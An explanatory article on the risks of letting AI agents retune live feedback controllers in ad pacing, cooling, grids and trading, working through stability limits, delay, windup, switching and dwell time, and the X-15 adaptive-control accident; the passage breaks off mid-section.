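# Oversight of AI agents that adjust live feedback controllers

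## What does an AI agent change when it adjusts a live controller?

A feedback controller measures a result, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Controllers hold the water temperature in cooling plants and the frequency of power grids. Software controllers spread advertising budgets over a day, adjust prices and pace the orders of large traders. Companies and researchers are now trying AI agents as supervisors of these controllers. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. A supervisory agent leaves the fast corrections to the controller and changes the controller's settings while the system runs. A poor setting can make a steady system oscillate or move further and further from its target, so the risk depends largely on which settings the agent can change and how often it may change them.

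### The loop and its settings

A room thermostat shows the parts of a control loop. The occupant chooses 20 °C, which is the setpoint. A sensor reads 18 °C, so the thermostat computes an error of two degrees and turns on the heater. The room warms, and the sensor reads again. Engineers call the room and its heater the plant, their term for whatever a controller acts on, such as a chiller, a grid, an ad campaign or a market position. The control loop is the full circuit of plant, measurement, controller and action. It is needed because disturbances, such as someone opening a window, move the temperature away from the setpoint. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as the active use of a system's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints.

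A simple thermostat switches the heater fully on or fully off. A better one sets the heater's power in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the target temperature and the measured one. The ratio of power to error is called the gain. With a gain of 500 watts per degree, an error of two degrees produces 1,000 watts. A higher gain warms the room faster, but the radiator takes minutes to heat up. The sensor still reads cold during that time, so the thermostat keeps the heater on and the room overshoots the target temperature.

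Delay causes the same problem in software. In *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, Chen (2025) describes campaigns in which advertisers pay per click. The charge appears only after a user has seen the ad and clicked on it, and the reporting system has processed the click. A controller that ignores this lag treats the low recorded spend as underspending and keeps raising the bid, so the campaign overspends when the late clicks come in. Chen suggests updating less often, using smaller gains, or estimating the spend not yet recorded.

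Most industrial controllers add two terms to the proportional one. The result is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the controller's output, $e$ is the error, and the three $K$s are gains. The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to the error accumulated over time and removes the small permanent error that proportional control alone would leave. The third in effect extrapolates the error a short way into the future, as FBSwiki's *PID Control* explains. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

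If the heater is already at full power, the integral term's sum keeps growing without any effect on the room, and the controller must later overshoot to bring the sum back down. Engineers call this weakness windup. *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices* (2026) notes the same hazard for an advertising bid stuck at its maximum. The paper uses a PID rule as its benchmark because such rules are close to what media traders run.

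Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan the best series of actions within stated limits. The controller applies the first action, then takes new measurements and plans again. According to Skogestad, MPC in the process industries usually sits above a layer of PID controllers and sends them setpoints.

### Four kinds of change

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model supervises a controller. In these designs, the model may choose settings such as reference values, constraints, gains and operating modes. For oversight, it is useful to sort these changes by what remains in place to contain a mistake, which gives four kinds in rising order of risk.

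The mildest change an agent can make is a new setpoint. The controller still reacts exactly as before, so a loop that was stable around the old target will usually be stable around the new one. If the setpoint is bad, the controller will accurately hold the wrong target. Chen notes that in ad pacing, a PID controller tracks the spending schedule it is given and cannot correct one based on a poor traffic forecast. A large change in setpoint can also push a valve or a bid to its limit, or move the plant outside the conditions the gains were chosen for. For example, a small rise in a bid may have almost no effect while the bid is below most rival bids, but a large effect once it enters the range where they cluster.

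Changing a gain alters how the loop responds to everything. Du and Chan treat a language model's mistakes as an error added to the ideal settings, and argue that if the error is bounded and the underlying loop is robust, the disturbance to the plant is bounded too. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and a proportional controller, $u = Ke$, shows why that caution is right. A setpoint that is wrong by one degree shifts the output by $K$ whatever the room's temperature, but a gain that is wrong by $\Delta K$ shifts it by $\Delta K \times e$, which is small only while the room is close to its target and grows as the room drifts away.

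*Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes a live test at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that replaced the pacing controller on small-budget ads with one that corrected in steps of several sizes. With standard settings, the pacing error rose by 88% and the volatility of the bid multiplier by 133%. The engineers attributed the swings to excessive gain. A damped version cut the pacing error by 13% and the volatility by 54% against the original controller, but it started slowly, and in one regime spending took nearly half a day to settle. People made all of these changes, but an AI agent with access to the same parameters could make them too. Chen reports that ad platforms commonly share one set of gains across all campaigns. On such a platform, a single edit would affect every advertiser at once.

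An agent can also change limits and alarms, such as the highest bid, the widest valve opening, or the temperature at which an alarm sounds. Widening a limit has no visible effect in normal operation, but it removes the protection that would have contained a bad setpoint or gain, and the loss stays hidden until that protection is needed. Tightening a limit is also risky because it can hold the controller at its maximum and cause windup.

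The fourth kind of change is to the control logic, the rules that determine which measurement drives which action and when the system switches mode. After such an edit, earlier tests of the loop are weak evidence of how it will behave. Du and Chan give their strongest rating to systems in which a language model writes controller code offline and engineers verify it before it reaches the plant. An agent that rewrites the logic of a running controller skips that check.

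The order is a rule of thumb, and a reckless setpoint can do more harm than a 1% trim to a gain.

All four differ from an arrangement in which the agent drives the equipment directly, issuing each valve position, motor command or order itself. Du and Chan place direct-drive systems at the weak end of their scale. Their example is RT-2, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, with essentially no formal guarantees. Under a supervisory design, if a call to the model times out, the controller keeps correcting with the last settings it received, though these may grow stale. An agent that drives the plant directly has no such controller beneath it unless the designers add one.

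### Layers and time scales

Large plants already separate fast decisions from slow ones. In the chemical industry, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), economic decisions about production levels are made every few hours or days, a supervisory layer turns them into targets, and a regulatory layer acts on those targets within seconds. In Du and Chan's version for language models, an inner loop runs in milliseconds and a model revises the settings every few seconds or minutes. People above both choose the objectives and can intervene. Skogestad says that decisions above the regulatory layer are often manual, and that most industrial plants have no separate optimisation layer. A supervisory agent is therefore likely to take over work that an operator does now and leave the PID controllers in place.

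The supervisor has to be slower than the loop beneath it because it must wait for the results of a change before acting on them. Suppose the inner loop closes the gap to a new setpoint exponentially, with time constant $\tau$. After a time $t$ it has closed a fraction $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ of the gap, which is 63% after one time constant, 86.5% after two, 95% after three and 98% after four. A supervisor that checks after one time constant will see more than a third of the gap remaining. If it then pushes further, it corrects an error that the inner loop was already removing, and the two layers begin to work against each other.

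Skogestad's rule is that the upper layer should be at least four times slower than the lower one, and preferably ten. At a ratio of three or less, the loops interact and resonate. For a cooling loop with a time constant of one minute, the supervisor's changes should therefore be four to ten minutes apart. Dirza, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures*, use a minimum ratio of five for a coordinator that shares a scarce resource among several units. They point out that a limit enforced only by the slow layer holds only in the long run, and the plant may breach it in the meantime. Hard limits therefore belong in the fast layer, and an agent that follows the timing rule is too slow to protect against a fast fault.

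Lowering the inner controller's gain slows the inner loop and so narrows the difference in speed between the layers, even though it looks like the cautious choice. An agent that can change both gains and setpoints could lower the gain, keep its old schedule of setpoint changes, and end up changing setpoints too quickly for the slower loop.

### Five sectors compared

The same scheme applies to very different systems. The ad-pacing interval in the table comes from Chen. The other time steps are typical orders of magnitude, and individual installations vary widely.

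| Sector | What is measured | What is moved | Usual time step | What an agent might adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Air and water temperatures, pressure, power use | Valves, fans, pumps, chillers | Seconds for local loops, minutes for plant targets | Water-temperature setpoint, number of chillers running, loop gains |
| Power grid | Frequency, voltage, line flows | Generator output, battery charging | Under a second to several seconds; minutes for economic dispatch | Output targets, strength of frequency response, reserve levels |
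| Trading | Prices, volumes, filled orders, position | Price, size, timing and venue of orders | Microseconds to seconds | Target share of volume, urgency, position limits |
| Pricing | Sales, stock, rivals' prices | Price or discount | Minutes to days | Target margin, size of price steps, floor and ceiling |
| Ad pacing | Spend against schedule | Bid or bid multiplier | About a minute to an hour | Spending schedule, gains, maximum bid |

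### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Some controllers retuned themselves before AI agents arrived. Snap's production pacing controller, which Apparaju and colleagues used as their baseline, divides the total distance its bids have recently travelled by their net movement. It takes larger steps when the ratio is near one, which indicates a steady trend, and smaller steps when the ratio is high, which indicates oscillation. This fixed rule, with optional bounds on the step size, is conventional automation. Chen's guide also deals with classical control methods and refers readers to the research literature for bidding strategies that use generative AI.

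The best-known working case of AI control is the cooling of Google's data centres, which uses a purpose-built system rather than a general language-model agent. Newer systems are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Honeywell announced Forge Cognition, which combines AI agents with simulations of a building and can coordinate actions across the building's existing systems. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) mentions one pilot, at NVIDIA's Voyager campus. The IT company NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned a trial from July 2026 of a system that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts the cooling to match. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes it as a proof of concept that the companies hope to commercialise.

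On power grids, conventional software sends generators new output targets every few seconds to hold the frequency steady. Du and Chan, drawing on earlier surveys, including one on power systems, conclude that language models are entering safety-critical control loops in several fields and that none of these fields has a proven bound on the models' errors. This is evidence of active research, but it does not establish that any control room lets a language model change live settings.

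Retailers, airlines and ride-hailing firms have long used software that adjusts prices by rule or statistical model. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, gives a hypothetical example of what an agent could add. A firm's AI searches the firm's records on a client, finds that the client has been trading less, and recommends a worse pricing tier. In some cases the finding goes straight to the pricing engine.

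Trading has the most activity, and two accounts of it seem to conflict. Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. At eToro, investors can delegate trades to their own agents inside sub-accounts with capped budgets. Robinhood offers ring-fenced agent accounts, and ThinkMarkets has an agent that can place trades but cannot touch client funds. The FMSB, drawing on discussions with its members, found in February 2026 that market-facing AI is not fully autonomous and remains under human supervision. It is most commonly used as an input to a larger system, such as a forecast of price or volume, and the FMSB understood that generative AI was not being used directly for trading.

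Most of the conflict arises because Chmiel and the FMSB cover different markets. Chmiel describes retail brokers and their customers, while the FMSB describes banks and other wholesale firms. Much of what Chmiel reports also happened after the FMSB had published, and the FMSB's finding rests on what its members told it. Ruppert takes a position between the two in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the regulator that oversees American brokers. He sees agents moving into early practical deployment and lists trade execution among the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore.

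Placing a trade also differs from retuning a trading algorithm. An agent that buys shares in a capped sub-account acts on the plant directly, and the cap limits how much of the client's money it can commit. An agent that raises the urgency setting of a bank's execution algorithm changes a controller, which then applies the new setting to every order it handles until someone changes it back. The FMSB's example of an algorithm that splits a large order according to AI forecasts of price and volume is closer to the second case, but the AI supplies only the inputs and the algorithm's rules stay fixed. Chmiel describes products that let agents place trades, but reports none that let an agent retune a firm's execution algorithm.

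## How can a small change make a control loop oscillate or run away?

A controller that paces an ad budget is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a campaign should spend $100 in each interval, and every extra cent on the bid raises spending by $10 per interval. Call this response $g$. After each interval the controller computes the error, which is the target minus the actual spending, and changes the bid by $k$ cents for every dollar of error. If $k$ is 0.08 and the campaign has spent $20 too little, the bid goes up by 1.6 cents. Spending then rises by $16, and a shortfall of $4 remains. In general,

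$$e_{t+1} = e_t - kg\,e_t = (1 - kg)\,e_t$$

The product $kg$, here 0.8, is the fraction of the error that one correction removes. Between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots, so the error changes sign every interval but still shrinks. At 1.5, for example, a $20 shortfall becomes a $10 excess and then a $5 shortfall. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct. The loop is therefore stable for any $kg$ between 0 and 2.

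### Delay lowers the limit

Clicks take time to reach the spending report. Suppose the controller sees each interval's spending one interval late, so that $e_{t+1} = e_t - kg\,e_{t-1}$, and a rival's higher bid causes a $20 shortfall. The shortfall lasts a second interval because the controller has not yet received the data showing it. The first correction then cuts it to $4, but the next correction responds to the second interval's $20 shortfall and turns the remaining $4 shortfall into a $12 excess.

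We can check whether such swings die away by substituting $e_t = z^t$, which gives $z^2 - z + kg = 0$. When $kg$ exceeds ¼, the two roots are a complex pair and $e_t$ oscillates. The product of the roots is $kg$, so each has size $\sqrt{kg}$, and the swings shrink only if $kg$ is below 1, which is half the limit without the one-interval delay.

For a delay of $d$ intervals, the loop is stable if and only if

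$$0 < kg < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits this result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and proves a version for two coupled quantities. The proof also shows that, exactly at the limit, the swings have a period of $4d+2$ intervals.

| Reporting delay | Upper limit of $kg$ | Behaviour at $kg = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Error shrinks by 80% per interval, without swings |
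| One interval | 1 | Swings with a period of 6.4 intervals, shrinking by 10.6% per interval |
| Two intervals | 0.618 | Swings with a period of 9.4 intervals, growing by 7.8% per interval |
| Three intervals | 0.445 | Swings with a period of 12.2 intervals, growing by about 13% per interval |

The row for two intervals comes from $z^3 - z^2 + 0.8 = 0$, which has one real root at −0.688 and a complex pair of magnitude 1.078. The original $20 shortfall becomes an excess of $31 by the sixth interval, a shortfall of $43 by the tenth and an excess of $64 by the fifteenth.

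An engineer or AI agent that tested $k = 0.08$ while reports arrived one interval late would see the swings die out and correctly judge the setting stable. If a backlog later delays the reports by another interval, the same setting is no longer stable, even though nobody has changed the controller.

### The plant can use up the margin

The limit applies to the product $kg$, so a stronger response from the plant affects stability in the same way as a higher controller gain. In advertising, the response changes constantly. Niu and Chen (2025), in *Stability and Controllability of Revenue Systems via the Bode Approach*, model ad pacing and find that the effect of a bid change on spending depends on how intense the auctions are. Their controller has to stay stable when the response is strongest and still react fast enough when it is weakest. Apparaju and colleagues find that small budgets aimed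 at large audiences are especially sensitive, with a minor change in the bid multiplier causing a disproportionate change in spending. An agent that copied a gain from a large campaign to a small one could therefore destabilise the small campaign, even if the gain had worked well for months in the large one.

Engineers use two margins to measure how far a loop's gain and lag can increase before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise, and the phase margin is the amount of phase lag that can be added. With $kg = 0.4$ and a two-interval delay, the gain margin is 0.618/0.4, or about 1.5. The loop stays stable if the delay grows to three intervals, where the limit on $kg$ is 0.445, but not if it grows to four, where the limit is 0.347.

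Smoothing noisy spending data can be unsafe because an average includes old data and so adds lag. In the live tests at Snap, Apparaju and colleagues tried to calm an oscillating controller by averaging the observed spending over 20 control cycles. This was the worst variant they tested, with a pacing error 173% higher than the production controller's and a bid multiplier 210% more volatile. Averaging the multiplier itself over ten cycles brought its volatility back to about the production level, but the pacing error was still 70% higher. In the worked example, a 20-interval average of the error lowers the limit on $kg$ from 2 to about 0.25, even with no reporting delay. Niu and Chen avoid moving averages for this reason and prefer a simple filter that gives recent spending more weight.

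### Saturation and windup

In the equations above, unstable swings grow without end. A real bid has a floor and a ceiling, so the swings usually stop growing at some size and then repeat. Engineers call this a limit cycle. Apparaju and colleagues use the term to describe the instability of their first design, in which spending surged above the plan, collapsed and settled again.

The ceiling also exposes the loop to windup, as with the heater stuck at full power. Niu and Chen's bid multiplier cannot exceed 1, because it only discounts the advertiser's maximum bid. In the worked example, suppose the maximum is 12 cents, a bid of 10 cents spends $100, and spending is reported without delay. If traffic then halves for ten intervals, each cent of the bid produces only $5 of spending. The controller soon reaches the maximum and spends $60 per interval. If it stores its calculated bid without capping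 it, the stored bid climbs by 3.2 cents per interval and reaches 42.8 cents by the end of the dip.

When traffic recovers, the campaign bids 12 cents and spends $120 per interval. The error is now −$20, which lowers the stored bid by only 1.6 cents per interval. The stored bid takes 20 intervals to fall back below the maximum, during which the campaign overspends by $400. The usual fix is to cap the stored bid at the maximum, which cuts the overspend here to about $25.

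An advertiser might even welcome the extra $400, since the campaign had underspent by $410 during the dip. The two amounts nearly match because the stored bid is a running sum of errors, so it returns to its starting value only when the errors cancel. An advertiser who cares only about the day's total therefore loses little. In a cooling plant, however, overcooling the servers in the evening does not undo the afternoon's heat.

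Saturation also misleads anyone who tunes by trial, because changing $k$ has no visible effect while the bid is stuck at its maximum. An agent might double $k$ to 0.16, see no response, and leave it there. Once traffic recovers, $kg$ is 1.6, which is above the limit for a loop with any reporting delay.

The danger is greater in a plant that drifts away from its target when left alone. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% per interval and the controller can push back by at most one unit. It can recover from a deviation of 4, since 4 × 1.2 − 1 = 3.8, but not from a deviation of 6, since 6 × 1.2 − 1 = 6.2. Once the deviation exceeds 5, no choice of gain helps and the loop runs away, meaning that the deviation keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

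### Loops tuned one at a time

Most plants have many loops, and engineers often tune each one separately. Suppose two ad campaigns compete in the same auctions. Each extra cent on one campaign's bid raises its own spending by $10 and cuts the other's by $8. Reports arrive one interval late, and both controllers use $k = 0.06$, so each loop has $kg = 0.06 \times 10 = 0.6$, below the stability limit of 1. Either campaign's spending settles if the other's bid is held fixed.

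The two controllers become unstable when they run together. If the first campaign overspends while the second underspends, the first controller lowers its bid, which also raises the second campaign's spending. At the same time, the second controller raises its own bid to increase that spending. The effective value of $kg$ is 0.06 × (10 + 8), or 1.08, for the gap between the two errors and 0.06 × (10 − 8), or 0.12, for their sum. By Matsunaga's theorem for coupled pairs, both values must be below the limit. The first is not, so the swings in the gap grow by about 4% per interval.

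Chen, Li and Shu (2026), in *Structure from Reasoning, Numbers from Search*, simulated a harder case in which two pumps feed four connected tanks and the controllers must hold the levels of the lower two. Each pump mainly affects the level on the opposite side. Raising pump 1 by one volt, with pump 2 fixed, lifts level 1 by 0.005 metres. But if a second controller uses pump 2 to hold level 2 constant, it has to cut pump 2 by about 3.6 volts, and level 1 falls by about 0.08 metres overall. Switching on the second loop therefore reverses the effect of pump 1 on level 1.

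The experiment avoided that problem by pairing each pump with the level it affects most. A standard method then tuned the two loops separately. The score added the tracking error to a penalty for pump movement, so lower was better. The separately tuned loops scored 28.6, while pumps left alone scored 22.7. Separate tuning reduced the tracking error only slightly, from 22.7 to 21.7, and the penalty for pump movement outweighed this gain. A language model that received the scores but no description of the plant reached 29.7 and drove both pumps to their limits. Chen and colleagues chose conflicting targets for the two levels to make separate tuning fail, so their result demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often real plants behave this way.

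### Positive feedback

A reversed effect is dangerous because the controller then amplifies the error instead of correcting it. In the pacing example, a wrong sign makes $kg$ negative. At −0.1, the error grows by 10% per interval and doubles in a little over seven intervals. It always grows in the same direction, so there is no oscillation to serve as a warning. An agent would cause this if it rewrote the control logic to subtract the target from the measurement instead of the measurement from the target.

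Positive feedback can also enter through the measurements. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a noise-cancelling system in an air duct. A microphone picks up the incoming noise, and a loudspeaker further along the duct plays a sound that cancels it. Some of the loudspeaker's sound travels back up the duct to the microphone, where the system treats it as more incoming noise. This coupling can destabilise a system that its designers had not thought of as a feedback loop.

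Prices in a market can run away in a similar way. If one seller's software sets its price at $a$ times a rival's price, and the rival's software sets its price at $b$ times the first seller's, each round of updates multiplies both prices by $ab$. If $ab$ is greater than 1, both prices rise without limit, even if each rule seems sensible to its owner.

### Switching between stable settings

So far the settings have stayed fixed while the loop ran. A supervisory agent changes them, and the changes can cause instability even when every setting is stable. *Polynomial Norms* (2017), a mathematics paper on norms built from polynomials, treats switched systems as one application and gives a very small example. Let two numbers describe the state of a loop, and let each setting act on them as a matrix:

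$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first setting turns $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$, and the second turns it into $(0, 2x)$. Applied twice in a row, either setting brings any disturbance to $(0, 0)$, so testing them separately would show no problem. But if the two settings alternate, starting from $(1, 0)$ with the second, the state goes to $(0, 2)$, then $(4, 0)$, then $(0, 8)$, then $(16, 0)$. The nonzero number doubles at each step and passes 1,000 after ten steps.

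Each setting would double the disturbance and then erase it, but each switch comes before the erasure, so the disturbance keeps growing. The pacing loop without delay can't grow this way, because its state is a single number and factors smaller than one shrink it in any order. That argument doesn't apply to a loop with delay, which also carries its past errors. There is no general test to use instead. The same paper cites a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether the worst sequence of switches has a long-run growth factor of at most one per step.

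Waiting solves the problem. Suppose that under any one setting a disturbance may first grow, but after $t$ steps is never more than $C r^t$ times its original size, where $C$ is at least 1 and $r$ is below 1. If the agent holds every setting for at least $T$ steps, each period multiplies the disturbance by at most $C r^T$. The disturbance must die out if this factor is below one, that is, if

$$T > \frac{\ln C}{\ln (1/r)}$$

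For $C = 3$ and $r = 0.9$, the formula gives 10.4, so 11 steps are enough. This minimum wait between changes is called the dwell time. In the matrix example, a dwell time of two steps is enough because every state has reached zero by then. *Adaptive Control* presents a theorem that any finite set of stable linear settings has a long enough dwell time, and adds that a long wait makes the system slow to respond when the plant changes.

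Under Skogestad's rule, the supervising layer should be at least four times slower than the loop beneath it. In this example, that requires a wait of about 38 steps, which is more than enough. A disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 55 over four time constants, so the rule fails to protect against switching only when a setting can amplify a disturbance by more than that before it settles.

The wait must apply to every change. A cap of six changes an hour does not enforce a ten-minute dwell time, because an agent could make all six within a minute. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a wait guarantees stability if it separates every pair of changes, but not if it holds only on average. Limits on the average wait can work, but they need their own, stricter calculation.

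The theory only partly fits language models. In Du and Chan's description, a model that resets a controller's parameters is one half of a switched system. The time the model needs to answer sets a minimum gap between changes, but nothing ensures that this gap is as long as the dwell time the plant requires. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so a model may move back and forth between two settings while conditions stay the same. A model that generates new gains each time is also not choosing from a finite list that someone has checked. The guarantee applies only if the same $C$ and $r$ hold for every setting the model is allowed to choose. *Adaptive Control* describes a second defence, hysteresis, in which the supervisor changes the controller only if the expected improvement exceeds a set threshold. This suppresses changes prompted by noise.

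### Why past data can mislead an agent

A working controller shapes the plant's operating records, so learning the plant's behaviour from them may not prevent all these mistakes. For example, suppose a thermostat supplies 500 watts for every degree the room is below 20 °C, and each 100 watts of heating keeps the room one more degree above the outside temperature. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 18.3 °C with the heater at 833 watts. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 16.7 °C with the heater at 1,667 watts.

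So in the record, more heating goes with a colder room. A line fitted to the data has a slope of minus two degrees per kilowatt, while the true effect is plus ten. The fitted slope equals minus one divided by the controller's gain, so it depends only on the thermostat and gives no information about the house. An agent that relied on this slope would reverse the sign of the control action and create the positive feedback described above. Adding the outdoor temperature to the record does not help in this simple case, because the heater's power moves in exact step with it and no calculation can separate the two effects.

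Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* that feedback makes a controller's actions depend on the noise in its measurements, which biases estimation methods that assume the two are independent. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) adds that some quantities that can be determined uniquely from an uncontrolled plant's data cannot be recovered once a controller is running. What can be recovered depends on what the analyst already knows about the controller and which inputs they can disturb.

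An engineer can measure the heater's effect on the room by deliberately disturbing its power. If the engineer adds 60 watts to the thermostat's output at random times and lets the room settle, the room warms by 0.1 °C. The thermostat responds by cutting its own output by 50 watts, so the heater's power rises by only 10 watts. Dividing 0.1 °C by 10 watts gives the true figure of one degree per 100 watts. This works because the random timing is unrelated to the weather.

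*Adaptive Control* reports that, with such test signals, data from a running loop generally lead to better controllers than data gathered with the loop open, because the loop concentrates the test signal at the frequencies that matter most for stability. Since the real plant is stable under the existing controller, Meroi and colleagues accept only models that would also be stable under it. In their experiments, this approach succeeded on unstable plants where methods without the restriction produced diverging models.

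Test signals are still needed after a model is good. *Adaptive Control* warns that one of its self-adjusting methods stops learning when the target stays constant and there is no test signal, even if the plant has changed, and that a large enough change can then make the loop unstable. A plant that has run quietly for months therefore gives an agent little recent evidence of how the plant would respond to an adjustment. A test signal can provide that evidence, but one strong enough to stand out from the noise also pushes the live plant off its target.

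## What do failures in flight and on the power grid show?

A controller can stay permanently at the edge of oscillation and use the swings to gauge how much gain its plant can take. In the 1960s, American engineers flew such a controller on the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, grid operators damped an oscillation with measures that also raised the voltage. No AI agent caused either event. The X-15's controller followed a fixed electronic rule, and conventional controls, protection devices and human operators ran the Iberian grid.

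### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 then climbed above most of the atmosphere and glided back. A tail surface that turns the aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect at 250,000 feet, so the plant's response (the $g$ of the ad-pacing example) went from large to nearly zero and back within minutes. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third had the MH-96, a Minneapolis Honeywell controller that set the gains itself.

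NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 set its gain. The MH-96 raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. NASA's engineers called the gain at which this oscillation began the critical gain. The method needed no measurement of speed or air density, and it worked well enough for 65 flights. The engineers judged the aircraft better than the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped the swings during re-entry earlier.

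The rule relied on one signal, the size of the oscillation within a band of frequencies. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise resembled oscillation and drove the gain down when the aircraft needed it. A large command could also saturate the electronics and mask the real oscillation, so the gain climbed above the critical value. During re-entry, the gain reached its maximum in thin air, and slack in the mechanical linkage delayed its fall as the air thickened.

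The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. NASA reported that on two flights, pitch commands used all of that speed and left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. On the one flight whose record the engineers published, a modest pitch command was enough to cause this because the pitch gain was far above its critical value.

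### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed the flight second by second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from the B-52 |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments |
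| 10:31:40 | In a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft exceeds the specified angles and starts drifting to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is slightly high but in good shape |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
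| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces begin swinging between their limits at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical fault came first, and *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (NASA, 2015) traces it to a commercial motor with a high-voltage part that arced in thin air. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and managers had not required a test under high-altitude conditions. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted.

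A cockpit instrument then misled Adams. It had two modes and did not show which was active, and according to Barshi and colleagues, his control movements fit a pilot reading it in the wrong mode. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. The original investigators speculated that he had become disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on the role of ground control, which had erratic data from 10:31:07 onwards but kept reassuring him. They thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

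Adams was out of the spin when the MH-96 began to oscillate, and the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented the oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but NASA notes that they had considered this harmless when they looked at the flight controls alone. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

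Control theorists later asked whether a better controller would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, dived, spun and developed the oscillation. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not overshoot in the wing-rocking manoeuvre or recover from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. This controller estimates how much of the tracking error comes from saturated actuators and leaves that part out when it adjusts its parameters.

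The simulation by Dydek and colleagues is evidence that a controller should not adapt to errors caused by its own actuators reaching their limits. Their broader conclusion, that modern controllers would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, is too strong because the 80% loss was an assumption and a new controller would not have corrected the display or ended ground control's silence. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data and found that the electrical and instrument failures substantially affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

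NASA has since returned to adaptive control, in a more limited form, for its Space Launch System rocket. The rocket relies mainly on a fixed-gain controller, and an adaptive part makes that controller more responsive when tracking errors are excessive and less responsive when it detects unwanted oscillation. According to NASA, engineers kept the design simple enough to analyse with classical stability margins, and in 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. Orr, who worked on the accident review, warns that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the X-15's oscillation. The review team used an older pencil-and-paper method called describing function analysis, which predicts when a loop will enter a limit cycle.

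### Controllers with stability proofs

The MH-96 worked by a rule of thumb. Theorists later designed adaptive controllers that they could prove stable under certain conditions. According to *Adaptive Control*, the designer must know the plant's delay, an upper limit on the complexity of its dynamics, and whether a positive control action raises or lowers the output. But real plants usually have fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as the lag of a valve or the flexing of a wing.

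In his thesis, Rohrs (1982) examined how these unmodelled dynamics affect the proofs. He concluded that none of the adaptive algorithms he considered could be used with confidence in practice, because they were very likely to become unstable. He extended the work with Valavani, Athans and Stein through analysis and simulation.

The example that became standard has a plant with two parts:

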